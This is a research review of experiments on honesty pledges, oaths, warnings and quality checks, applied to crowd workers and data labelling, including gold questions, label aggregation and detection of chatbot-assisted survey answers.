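In *Honesty pledges for the behaviorally-based regulation of dishonesty*, Peer and Feldman (2021) tested a pledge over repeated opportunities to cheat, and combined it with fines in some groups. They used an online version of the matrix task. Some participants had to supply the two numbers that added up to 10, while others only had to claim they had found them.

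The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Honesty Pledges to Curb Dishonesty and Relieve Regulatory Burden* reports studies of whether pledges reduce dishonesty. In the first, with 1,158 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, those who could simply claim success took about twice as much in bonuses as those who could not. A pledge reduced that gap by up to 33 percent. In a second study, with 480 Israelis, a pledge combined with a fine reduced the gap by up to 50 percent, and the threat of a fine did not weaken the pledge's effect.

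Peer and Feldman also found that the pledge affected "brazen liars", who cheat a lot, and people who score low on a measure of following rules. Similarly, the best oath in the megastudy roughly halved the share of people who reported no income at all. One would expect the opposite from self-concept maintenance, because the theory concerns people who cheat a little and want to feel honest.

Peer, Mazar and colleagues then asked in *Honesty pledges* whether it matters how people make the promise. Participants made a specific pledge to report a solution only after carefully verifying that two numbers added up to 10. In four experiments with more than 5,000 people in total, some ticked a box, some copied the text by hand, and some added a name, initials or a platform ID.

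The first experiment gave pledges only modest support. Participants who had to prove their answers solved 30 percent of the grids, while those who didn't need proof claimed to have solved 48 percent. Ticking a box reduced this over-reporting by 17 percent and copying the pledge reduced it by 25 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. Only copying the pledge and adding an ID clearly reduced it, by 35 percent. In the second experiment, copying the pledge worked, as did signing with a first name or initials, but typing an anonymous ID did not.

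Peer and colleagues conclude from this that merely reading and agreeing to a pledge is mostly ineffective, but their later experiments do not fit that conclusion well. In the third experiment, people who only ticked a box to agree to the pledge claimed to have solved 23 percent fewer grids than people who made no pledge, and people who copied the pledge claimed 27 percent fewer. Copying had a small advantage over reading across the experiment (d = 0.11).

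The fourth experiment followed people over two sets of 15 grids, with a five-minute video in between. In the first set, people who made no pledge claimed to have solved 40 percent of the grids. Those who ticked a box to pledge claimed 33 percent, and those who copied the pledge claimed 28 percent. After the video, the figures were 41, 36 and 29 percent. People who repeated the tick-box pledge claimed only 31 percent, while repeating the copied pledge made almost no difference.

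The effect of the copied pledge therefore lasted through a short break. But after both kinds of pledge, claims rose gradually within the first set, and the whole exercise was far shorter than a day of labelling.

The megastudy found almost no benefit from retyping in general, while these experiments found some, possibly because retyping only helps if the text is good. Retyping the megastudy's specific oath raised compliance by 12.6 points over the control group, compared with 5.0 points for ticking it. Zickfeld suggested to Scientific American that retyping makes people think about the text and so strengthens oaths that already work. This is a guess, because the overall test for such differences between oaths was not significant.

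### Crowd workers under oath

The experiment closest to data work tested a vaguer promise. In *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to flip a coin ten times and fill in a short survey. Workers earned another 10 cents for each head they reported. Half of them first saw a screen that asked, "do you swear upon your honor to answer the following questions truthfully?" All but two of these workers agreed, before they knew what the task was.

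The researchers measured both lying and shirking. Honest reports of ten coin flips would average five heads, so a higher average across hundreds of people indicates lying. They detected shirking by timing how long each worker spent on the page. They had asked 28 students to flip a coin ten times as fast as they could, and the fastest took 27 seconds, so any worker who finished in under 30 seconds almost certainly hadn't flipped the coin.

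| | No oath | Oath |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of heads reported | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| Reported ten heads out of ten | 17.8% | 12.9% |
| Finished too fast to have flipped the coin | 42.6% | 40.0% |
| Time on the rest of the survey | 214 seconds | 243 seconds |

The oath reduced over-reporting of heads by about a fifth, mostly because fewer people claimed ten out of ten. It did not significantly reduce shirking. Four in ten workers made up a number without doing the task, whether or not they had sworn to be truthful.

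This is the most worrying result for a data project, because a labeller who guesses without reading the text does much the same thing as a worker who reports heads without flipping a coin. An oath to tell the truth may not reach people who think of skipping the work as a shortcut rather than a lie. Supporters of specific pledges could fairly reply that the oath never mentioned flipping the coin, and that "I will flip the coin ten times before I answer" might have done better, but Jacquemet and colleagues did not test such wording.

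Workers under oath did spend about 30 seconds longer on the rest of the survey, which is an encouraging sign about effort. Jacquemet and colleagues speculate that workers saw the survey questions as useful and the coin as a tedious way to produce a random number. If so, workers may take more care under oath when they can see what the data is for.

The researchers also tried using an oath to screen workers' reports. They asked workers who had not sworn anything beforehand to swear afterwards that their number was true, and the answer did not affect their pay. About a tenth refused, and 62 percent of them had claimed ten heads, compared with 13 percent of those who swore. Workers who had finished too quickly were also more likely to refuse. A labelling company could use the same question to decide which batches to inspect first, although workers would probably stop refusing once they learned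 that refusing led to an inspection.

### The average across studies

*Committed Dishonesty* (2023), an earlier meta-analysis by Zickfeld and other researchers, combined 124 measured effects of oaths, pledges and honour codes. The average effect was d = 0.27 (95 percent interval 0.19 to 0.36), as Zickfeld and colleagues report in the megastudy. There were signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The strictest correction for this bias reduced the average to 0.14.

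Seven new preregistered experiments with 7,566 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and Mexico support the lower figure (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*). An oath reduced the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth, equivalent to d = 0.13. It did less when participants also felt committed to a partner, for instance because the two shared the winnings, and the researchers could then no longer detect a clear reduction in dishonesty. For the same reason, a pledge might have little effect on data workers who share answers in a private group chat.

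The corrected average, the seven experiments and the megastudy all give a typical effect of about 0.09 to 0.14. Results vary a great deal between studies, so a particular pledge in a particular setting could work noticeably better or not at all.

### The British VAT declaration

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has the most profitable honesty pledge on record, if its figures are right. It added a declaration that businesses had to complete before filling in an online value added tax (VAT) return. The change cost £8,000 and, according to HMRC's slides (HMRC, 2019), raised more than £200 million in additional tax during a 12-month randomised trial. That is an average of more than £130 from each of 1.5 million businesses.

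The slides do not give a margin of error or explain how HMRC calculated the total, which matters because VAT bills vary enormously and a few large businesses could shift the result. HMRC still planned to analyse whether the effect wore off among businesses that file monthly, quarterly or annually. HMRC's *Upfront Honesty Declaration*, published separately, is based on 20 interviews about how business people experienced the prompt. These can help explain how people reacted, but they cannot confirm the £200 million total.

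The declaration also combined an appeal to honesty with a warning. In the text Peer and colleagues quote, the taxpayer acknowledges that they "may have to pay financial penalties and face prosecution" for false information. Businesses may have reported more because they felt bound by a promise, or because the form reminded them that HMRC prosecutes people. A trial that compares this declaration with no declaration cannot separate these two explanations.

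Later results were less impressive. In *Developing HMRC’s digital prompts*, Miskin reports that the VAT trials succeeded but that similar declarations in sections of the income tax return were inconclusive. Versions that asked people to type their name did slightly better than tick-boxes. HMRC withdrew these declarations after professional bodies objected to their use where an agent files the return. A similar problem can arise in data work, where the person who accepts the terms of a job may not be the person who does it.

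Researchers are also trying pledges outside tax. In *Behavioral intervention to increase honest responses using pledges* (2025), Hristova, Schmidtke and colleagues studied pledges with people applying to volunteer. Zickfeld's team has discussed with a local hospital whether an oath would get people to return more of the medical equipment they borrow.

### Conscience or clarity

A worker who makes a pledge like "I will read each post in full before I label it" learns what the job requires and also promises to do it. If any improvement in the labels comes mostly from the information, a company needs better instructions and can leave out the pledge.

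The megastudy's ranking suggests that clarity matters. The two best oaths named an act and stated a rule, while "I am an honest person" did no better than the baseline. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of self-concept maintenance, in which reminding people of their honest character should restrain them. Shalvi's interpretation, in Scientific American, is that subtle hints are not enough and that being clear helps. But clarity cannot explain the whole ranking, because the third-best oath appealed to conscience by warning that dishonest reports would take money from the Red Cross.

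Some of the cheating recorded in these experiments may be confusion. Zickfeld and colleagues excluded 720 people who reported more income than they had earned. Over-reporting only raised their tax, so most of them had probably made a mistake. Other people must have under-reported by mistake, and their reports stayed in the data as dishonesty. A confused participant can learn which number to enter from an oath that mentions "my final income from the sorting task."

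The matrix experiments have a similar problem. In the first experiment by Peer and colleagues, the participants who had to prove their answers solved 30 percent of the grids but claimed to have solved 37 percent. Some were probably guessing, since a wrong answer carried no penalty, and others had presumably added up wrongly. So up to two-fifths of the gap between the grids solved and those claimed by participants who didn't have to prove their answers could come from something other than lying. A pledge to verify each answer carefully might reduce those errors without making anyone more honest. That would still help a labelling company, which wants fewer wrong labels whatever their cause.

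Attention could also explain HMRC's experience. HMRC said the VAT declaration disrupted customers' "auto pilot" approach to filing. In a separate two-year trial, it added prompts to income tax returns to point out likely errors and link to guidance. The prompts made no appeal to honesty, but HMRC credits them with £26 million in extra revenue.

There is better evidence that promising itself reduces lying. Urban (2025), in *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest*, describes three experiments with 7,200 people in Norway and the United States. Participants silently guessed the result of a die roll and could win $100 by saying that they had guessed correctly. About 28 percent of the control group lied. Asking people to promise that they would report truthfully reduced lying by seven percentage points, but the promise had no effect when the form had "Yes" already selected. Both forms gave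 people much the same information, which suggests that the act of choosing to promise made the difference. The prize was also far larger than the pennies at stake in most of these games.

The coin-flip oath also supports this view. It contained nothing about the rules of the task, which workers had not yet seen, and fewer of them claimed ten heads. Attention to the text seems less important than one might expect. Peer and colleagues found that people who copied a pledge remembered it much better than people who ticked a box, but better memory did not explain why they cheated less.

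None of these studies compared a specific pledge with the same words presented as a plain notice. Zickfeld and colleagues acknowledge the gap and cite one earlier study in which oaths did better than reminders. A labelling company could test this by randomly assigning workers to four versions of a task: ordinary instructions, the same instructions plus a clear rule ("Read each post in full"), a general promise to be honest, and a promise to follow the clear rule. If the rule alone did as well as the promise to follow it, the company would have no reason to ask for the promise.

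Until someone runs that test, the most plausible view is that making a promise has a small effect of its own and that clear wording adds to it, partly by preventing mistakes. A company that wants to try a pledge should state the specific rule in it, leave the box unticked so that workers tick it themselves, and ask them to pledge again when a new batch begins.

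## The case that pledges do nothing or backfire

Sceptics of honesty pledges accept that some pledges have reduced cheating in some experiments. They argue that the result depends on wording and setting in ways nobody can predict, so an organisation that adds a pledge is gambling. The megastudy's researchers could not forecast which of their own oaths would work best, which helps the sceptics' case.

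They also argue that a pledge can increase cheating. It may suggest that cheating is common, as a notice banning AI tools might, or it may provoke reactance, the urge to do something because someone has tried to forbid it.

Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2019), in *Content Matters*, put these forces into one inequality. A person lies if

m − S − C + R > 0,

where m is the extra money from lying, S is the punishment they expect, C is their discomfort at lying, and R is the satisfaction of defying a request to be honest. R counts only if someone has made such a request. A successful pledge raises C. A pledge that makes cheating look normal lowers C, and one that irritates people raises R. Nothing in the inequality determines which change is largest, so the question needs experiments.

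### Copying from the next seat

The strongest evidence that a pledge can do harm comes from a field experiment in undergraduate exams. Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2021, *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams*) had some students sign a declaration before the exam, promising not to use unauthorised materials, give help to other students or take help from them.

The researchers inferred copying from the students' multiple-choice answers. Even students who sit apart agree on many answers, since they took the same course and may fall for the same wrong ones. Suppose they usually agree on 19 of 30. One pair of neighbours who agree on 24 proves little, but if neighbours throughout the hall agree more often than students who sit apart, some neighbours have probably copied.

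Under ordinary supervision, at least 7.7 percent of neighbouring pairs had copied, and copying was more common among pairs of weaker students. Signing the declaration doubled the overall rate, and close supervision eliminated copying.

*Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky, 2019), an earlier version of the study, attributes the increase to students of below-average ability, who presumably had the most to gain from a neighbour's answers. It names reactance and a weakened norm of academic integrity as likely causes. In the published version, Cagala and colleagues emphasise the weakened norm, based on additional experiments. On this account, the declaration changed what students believed about their classmates' honesty.

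This result is a serious problem for supporters of specific pledges because the declaration followed their recommendations. It named the forbidden acts, and students signed it before the temptation arose.

This effect may not carry over to crowd work, though. The students began with high expectations of one another's honesty, and a declaration can weaken that belief only in people who hold it. Workers who already assume that everyone else uses a chatbot have less trust to lose. If this explanation is right, the risk is greatest in small teams of experts who trust one another, such as doctors who grade medical answers, but nobody has tested this.

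### A laboratory result that did not last

*Content Matters* seemed to explain why some pledges work and others backfire. Participants in a Nuremberg laboratory answered a 15-minute survey about inheritance tax. A computer then drew a number from one to six for each of them, and they earned €5 if they reported a five and nothing otherwise. The computer recorded the draws, so the researchers knew who lied.

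Three of the four groups signed a declaration on arrival. In the ethical version, participants acknowledged "the principles of ethically sound behavior". In the neutral version, they promised not to break the rules in the instructions, and the sanction version added that rule-breakers could be excluded from future experiments.

The same researchers then registered two replications, one online (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2020) and one in laboratories in Munich and Konstanz (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2022). *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments* (Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the combined results. The table shows the share of people who lied among those who had not drawn a five and so could gain by lying.

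| Declaration | 2019 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% of 65 | 32.5% of 246 |
| Ethical | 11.6% of 43 | 31.1% of 228 |
| Neutral | 36.5% of 74 | 36.0% of 89 (online only) |
| Sanction | 46.5% of 71 | 31.3% of 217 |

In the 2019 paper, the ethical declaration reduced lying by 16 percentage points and the threat increased it by 19. Both differences were statistically significant, but the groups were very small. Only five people lied after signing the ethical declaration, and by a rough calculation, that result would not have been significant if one more had lied.

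Both effects fell to near zero in the larger sample. The regressions in the online appendix to Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2023) show a reduction of 1.4 points for the ethical declaration and 1.2 points for the threat. With a standard error of 4.3 points, the 95 percent intervals run from a reduction of about 10 points to an increase of about 7. The results were similar in the laboratory and online, although the estimates for each half are less precise.

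The reactance finding disappeared too. In 2019 the researchers measured reactance with a questionnaire that included statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me." Among the most reactant third of participants, 78 percent of those who signed the threat lied, compared with 22 percent of those who signed nothing. The threat made almost no difference among the least reactant third, so its effect was about 57 percentage points larger in the most reactant third. In the later data that gap was 3 points, and the interval (−18 to 23) excludes anything close to the original figure.

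The 2024 paper reports a redesigned version of the 2019 study, with new data. The team redesigned it after referees questioned the first version's statistical power and whether participants were guessing what the researchers wanted. The 2024 paper mentions the earlier one only in a footnote about the redesign, and a reader who finds only *Content Matters* could easily take its advice about avoiding threats as established. The later results should replace the earlier ones because the new study had nearly three times as many participants and the researchers registered their plans in advance.

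### Honour codes and warnings

A pledge might also be weaker than the alternatives. In *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (2015), Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues compared an honour code with a warning about consequences, first among students in India taking an online algorithms exam and then among Mechanical Turk workers in India and the United States. Each experiment also had a control group that saw neither message.

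The researchers caught exam cheats by checking answers to a free-response question for plagiarism and by setting up a decoy website that appeared at the top of the results when a student searched for an exam question. The site had a button that was supposed to reveal the answer but never did. Two students answered a question about "risky edges" in a graph by copying text from an ornithology paper on cowbirds, the first search result for that phrase.

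The Mechanical Turk workers earned 30 cents for a survey that asked them to guess what a website called pualikoa.com was for. They got another dollar if all five guesses matched the site. The researchers repeatedly instructed them not to visit it and checked its visitor logs to see who had.

Both messages had to be typed out. Workers in the honour-code group promised not to visit other websites or get help from other people. The warning told workers that cheats could lose their payment, be blocked from the researchers' future tasks and be reported to other requesters. These are the shares of participants who cheated:

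| | No message | Honour code | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, August 2014 (404 students) | 34% | 25% | 15% |
| Exam, February 2015 (199 students) | 26% | 26% | 13% |
| Mechanical Turk, India (394 workers) | 42% | 36% | 18% |
| Mechanical Turk, US (1,730 workers) | 19% | 15% | 10% |

(The honour-code rates in the last three rows follow from the numbers of participants and cheats in the paper.)

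The warning cut cheating by about half in every sample, although the difference in the smaller exam was not quite significant. The honour code had no significant effect in any sample. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise on a website than by one on paper, because they are used to agreeing to terms of service they never read.

But cheating was lower with the honour code in three samples and about the same in the fourth. Combining all four gives a reduction of about four percentage points, with a rough 95 percent interval from half a point to eight points. "Not significant" is therefore a poor description of the combined results. The plainest oath in the megastudy achieved a similar reduction.

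The honour code also made cheats less willing to confess. On the last page of the survey, the researchers asked workers whether they had visited the site. In India, 38 percent of the cheats who had seen no message admitted it, compared with 10.5 percent of those who had typed the honour code. If the researchers had relied on confessions, they would have found that about 16 percent of workers cheated without the code and 4 percent with it, and concluded that the code prevented three-quarters of the cheating. A labelling company that adds a pledge and then asks workers whether they used a chatbot could overestimate the pledge's effect in the same way.

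About 14 percent of workers who saw the warning abandoned the survey, compared with 7 percent of those who saw the honour code. Some may have been honest people who feared a false accusation. Even if the workers who left would have cheated at the usual rate, the warning's effect would remain significant.

Warnings don't always work either. In *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, Dench and Joyce found that telling students their teachers could detect plagiarism had little effect, while telling them they had been caught reduced their later attempts to cheat by at least 65 percent.

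Other exam studies have produced conflicting results on pledges, partly because they measure cheating less directly. *Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?* reports a randomised experiment in which honesty statements had no significant effect on students' exam performance. But performance is a doubtful measure of cheating. In the August 2014 exam, students who cheated answered 30 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 40 percent for the other students.

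By contrast, *The Effect of An Integrity Statement on Exam Cheating by Accounting Students* (Ariail, Khayati and Hulsey, 2025) analysed 8,465 online exams monitored by proctoring software, which flagged less suspicious behaviour when an exam began with an integrity statement. But the statement also threatened a failing grade and suspension, so the threat may explain the difference. The software's suspicion scores are also rough. One student got a high score because a dog came in and started a noisy scuffle.

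### Publication bias in nudge research

Pledges are a kind of nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose. Sceptics can point to a wider dispute about whether published studies exaggerate the effects of nudges.

In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43. They saw signs of publication bias but concluded that nudges generally work. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data. After correcting for this bias, they estimated an average effect of 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. They added that effects varied widely between studies, so some nudges may still work.

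Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished. DellaVigna and Linos avoided that problem in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining all the trials that two American nudge units had run, published or not. Nudges in academic journals changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those in the units' trials changed it by only 1.4 points.

The average effect of all nudges is a poor estimate of the effect of pledges, because it includes very different interventions, such as automatic pension enrolment and smaller plates. Publication bias helps explain why early results on pledges looked so impressive, but the large preregistered experiments still found small effects.

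### How well the defenders' replies hold up

Defenders of pledges can fairly object that the ethical declaration in the 2024 paper was badly worded, since it never mentioned reporting a number. The objection doesn't apply to the exam declaration or the Mechanical Turk honour code, which both named the forbidden acts. Specific wording may help, but it doesn't guarantee that a pledge will work.

A weaker reply is that people cheated too little for a pledge to make a difference. This has some force against the Ten Commandments replication, but in the 2024 paper there was plenty of cheating to reduce. About a third of the people who signed nothing lied, almost exactly the share who under-reported in the megastudy's control group. Among the Indian Mechanical Turk workers, the share was 42 percent.

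The setting may matter more. Cagala and colleagues cite an experiment by Schild and colleagues in which a promise reduced dishonesty by about eight points when nobody could observe the lie but had no clear effect when the researchers could. They also cite work by Jacquemet and colleagues in which an oath made no difference in a neutrally described game. They suggest that an oath's effect may depend on whether the task explicitly describes a false report as a lie. Neither condition explains every result, because the megastudy's software also recorded each person's true income and several oaths still worked. If pledges work only in certain settings, the sceptics are right that their results are hard to predict.

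The best-supported reply is that the studies were too small. In the megastudy, the most effective oath cut the share of people who under-reported by 12.8 points, and the plainest oath cut it by 3.8. The intervals in the 2024 paper exclude a reduction as large as 12.8 points but easily include one of 3.8. An 80 percent chance of detecting a four-point drop would have required about 2,000 people in each group, roughly nine times as many as the researchers had. Even if this reply is right, an effect that takes thousands of people to detect will not fix a badly contaminated dataset.

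There is less evidence that pledges do harm than that their effects are weak. The backfire found in the laboratory in 2019 did not replicate, and none of the 21 oaths in the megastudy produced lower average compliance than no oath. But none of the defenders' replies explains why copying in exams doubled. The wording of that pledge was specific, and a lack of statistical power doesn't explain an effect in the wrong direction. A pledge probably won't increase cheating in most settings, but a company that introduces one should compare it with no pledge on a random share of its workers, and should measure cheating by some means other than asking them.

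## The case for checks and consequences

People who favour checks don't want data quality to depend on what workers intend. A labelling company can't observe honesty, but it can check whether a worker notices an obvious error, whether two other people give the same label, and whether a 100-word answer was typed or pasted in. If the company usually catches bad work, and the worker loses money or future jobs as a result, it has less need to appeal to workers' consciences. The warning that halved cheating in Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues' experiments supports this view, although a threat of consequences will deter less if workers learn that nobody is checking.

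Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, complain that annotation for language models relies on "an honor code" or on cumbersome checking by experts. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, put the responsibility on whoever designs the task, and point out that effective safeguards already exist. But each safeguard covers only part of the problem. Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub* recommends separate, targeted checks for inattention, AI-generated answers and multiple accounts run by one person.

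### Gold questions

Suppose a company hides ten yes/no gold questions in a batch and accepts workers who get at least eight right. Of the 1,024 ways to answer them, 56 contain eight or more correct answers, so someone who guesses passes about 5.5 percent of the time. A worker who is right 90 percent of the time passes about 93 percent of the time. The last column shows a longer test with the same pass mark of 80 percent.

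| Worker | Right on each question | Passes with 10 questions | Passes with 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 50% | 5.5% | Less than 0.01% |
| Guesses half, takes care over the rest | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| Takes care over everything | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| Copies a chatbot that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 93% | 98% |

Ten gold questions are enough to stop most workers who guess every answer, but not those who answer half the batch carelessly. Adding more questions helps catch the careless workers but not those who copy answers instead of working them out, because a copyist is as likely as a careful worker to pass a test of any length.

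If a chatbot is better at the task than people are, a performance test even favours participants who copy its answers. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyses the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants from mid-2025 and reports that about 9 percent submitted answers apparently taken from AI or another outside source. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

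A smaller study, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), found the opposite. It gave 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk a survey about drones and recorded how they typed and pasted. Only 67 percent of suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91 percent of the others, although every chatbot the researchers tried could answer it. Xu and Malkin think these people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Nearly all of them came from Mechanical Turk. So a gold question can catch chatbot users who are also careless, but a company can't count on them being careless.

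Gold questions are hard to write for preference data because people can reasonably disagree about which of two replies is better. Liu and colleagues use a reward model, a program trained to predict which reply people will prefer, and select the pairs it is most certain about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human choice more than 90 percent of the time in the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

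An experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific compared these realistic gold questions with obvious instructions such as "Please select the first option". Mistakes on the realistic questions were a better sign of poor work on the ordinary items. But a pair that is easy for a reward model is probably easy for a chatbot too, so questions chosen this way don't expose annotators who copy a chatbot's answers.

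Liu and colleagues show mathematically why extra gold questions help less than one might expect. If a worker's effort were fixed, the uncertainty about whether they pass would shrink exponentially as the number of questions, n, grew. But a worker who knows about the test can reduce their effort until they are just good enough to pass. The uncertainty then shrinks no faster than 1/√(n log n), so going from 10 questions to 1,000 reduces it only about 17-fold. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

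### Several labels for each item

A company can also have several people label the same item. If three workers are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time.

A vote gives a guesser as much weight as an expert. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each worker is without any gold questions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation, which in practice goes like this:

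1. Treat the majority label for each item as its provisional answer.
2. Compare each worker's labels with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that worker gives each label when a given answer is correct. One worker may catch every toxic comment but also condemn many harmless ones.
3. Use these error rates to work out how probable each answer is for each item. This gives reliable workers more influence.
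4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated answers until the results stop changing.

For example, suppose half of all comments are toxic. The method has estimated that worker A is right 95 percent of the time and that workers B and C are right 60 percent of the time. A labels a comment toxic, while B and C label it harmless. For each answer, step 3 multiplies how common the answer is by the chance that each worker would have given the label they did:

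toxic: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076

harmless: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009

The comment is therefore toxic with a probability of 0.076 / 0.085, or about 89 percent, even though the majority called it harmless.

The Dawid–Skene method can be a worthwhile improvement over a simple majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre annotators and three labels per item. Dawid–Skene recovered the right label 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 85.4 percent for a majority vote. When annotators' mistakes depended on the true answer, the figures were 88.1 and 79.4 percent. Both simulations were designed so that annotators' errors were independent of one another.

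Real errors often aren't independent. If B and C both copy the same chatbot, they repeat its mistakes, and the method counts one opinion twice. It may also rate them as the most reliable workers because they agree with each other. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI annotators, two of which share mistakes. In that example, a method that assumes independence chooses the wrong label even when given each annotator's correct error rate.

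It wouldn't help much if the workers used different chatbots, either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Models from different developers shared almost as many mistakes as models from the same developer. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat every method of combining the judges' answers, and on one dataset Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain vote. *JABER* (2026) proposes tracking both the possibility that the label is correct and the possibility that the annotators share a bias whenever they agree.

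Aggregation can also erase honest disagreement. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) collected 9,587 judgments of whether Reddit posts showed psychological distress, to learn how communities such as veterans and mothers differ. Treating one answer as correct would count a minority's view as error. Repeated labelling therefore suits factual questions best, and even there three labels cost three times as much as one.

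### Attention checks and identity checks

An attention check is an instruction or question that anyone who reads it should get right, such as "select disagree for the third option below". These checks catch people who click without reading, but they can't show whether someone who reads is thinking hard about the answer.

Checks sometimes reveal that a whole project has failed. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowd workers to evaluate summaries, with screening, several pilots and a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24 percent of the workers passed. Two AI models passed the same check, so a company using it to select "attentive humans" would have accepted both models and rejected most of the workers.

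AI can now get through much harder screening. Political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completed online surveys and evaded nearly all existing detection methods, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). ResearchDMR objected in a reply that passing one survey is much easier than staying undetected on a platform that verifies identities and tracks each account over time.

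Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that used a detection tool built by Prolific to examine how common such agents are. In a test, the tool correctly identified all 125 surveys that AI had completed and all 124 that people had completed. It then flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and about 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk.

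Prolific funded the study and employs its lead author. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because they have no access to the tool. The test was also small. It produced no false alarms among 124 people, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4 percent, or about 240 false accusations for every 10,000 honest workers.

Identity checks address a different problem, which is that the person doing the work may not be the person the company hired. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that apparent bots on Mechanical Turk were actually people in other countries, some with little English, and that people were buying and selling worker IDs on Facebook. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a similar trade in accounts on AI-training platforms such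 as Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI. If a project needs native speakers or qualified nurses, every label from a bought account is suspect.

Screening workers by reputation is a poor substitute for verification. Xu and Malkin admitted only people with approval ratings above 98 percent, but 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers in their standard survey still came from closely related internet addresses, which may mean that groups were working together. They found no such pattern among Prolific workers.

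A trial task gives a company more direct evidence. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only the people who did well. That removes many careless workers and fake accounts before the expensive part begins. But neither a trial nor a passport scan shows whether someone who passes will later hand the work to a chatbot.

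### Records of how the work was done

Process records come closest to detecting substitution. With workers' knowledge, a company can record when they type, paste, click or leave the page. A long answer that appears without matching keystrokes probably came from somewhere else.

Xu and Malkin flagged people mainly for repeated copying and pasting, and added anyone who admitted using AI. In the standard survey, they flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. These figures are estimates, because they could not confirm who had used AI. Prolific's own study looked for AI agents that complete surveys by themselves, whereas Xu and Malkin counted anyone who used AI for even one written answer.

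Some records were much more useful than others. About 31 percent of participants copied or pasted something at least once, so a single instance is weak evidence. Flagging participants who switched away from the page produced many false alarms and missed many suspected users. The number of mouse clicks was useless.

Speed was also a poor indicator of AI use. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the common assumption that AI users finish early. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use in their crowdsourced data, 64 percent had treated unusually fast work as a sign of it.

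Asking workers whether they had used AI was also unreliable. All the Prolific workers denied it, including those whose pasting suggested otherwise, even though Xu and Malkin had promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay.

Process records work best for written answers. When a worker chooses the better of two replies, the record may contain only a click, which looks the same whoever judged the replies. For red-teaming, a developer may already have a better record. If the sessions took place on its own system, it can check the server logs to see whether they happened and how the model responded.

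### Expert audits and live feedback

In an audit, an expert redoes a random sample of the work. Audits can catch mistakes that every worker makes, which would look like consensus if several workers labelled the same item. They are also the main way to discover that the instructions were misleading.

The number of labels an expert must check to find a bad one depends on how common bad labels are. If 5 percent are bad, an expert who checks 20 has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, and needs to check about 60 for a 95 percent chance. If 1 percent are bad, reaching that 95 percent chance takes about 300 checks. A company can therefore measure widespread carelessness with a small sample, but it will easily miss a single dishonest worker among hundreds unless it samples each worker's labels separately.

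Auditors are also less reliable at judging where a text came from than whether it is right. In Xu and Malkin's study, two human raters missed 11 people whom the process records had flagged and suspected 6 whom the records had not flagged. The raters did fairly well overall, but Xu and Malkin expect the task to get harder as AI users become less obvious.

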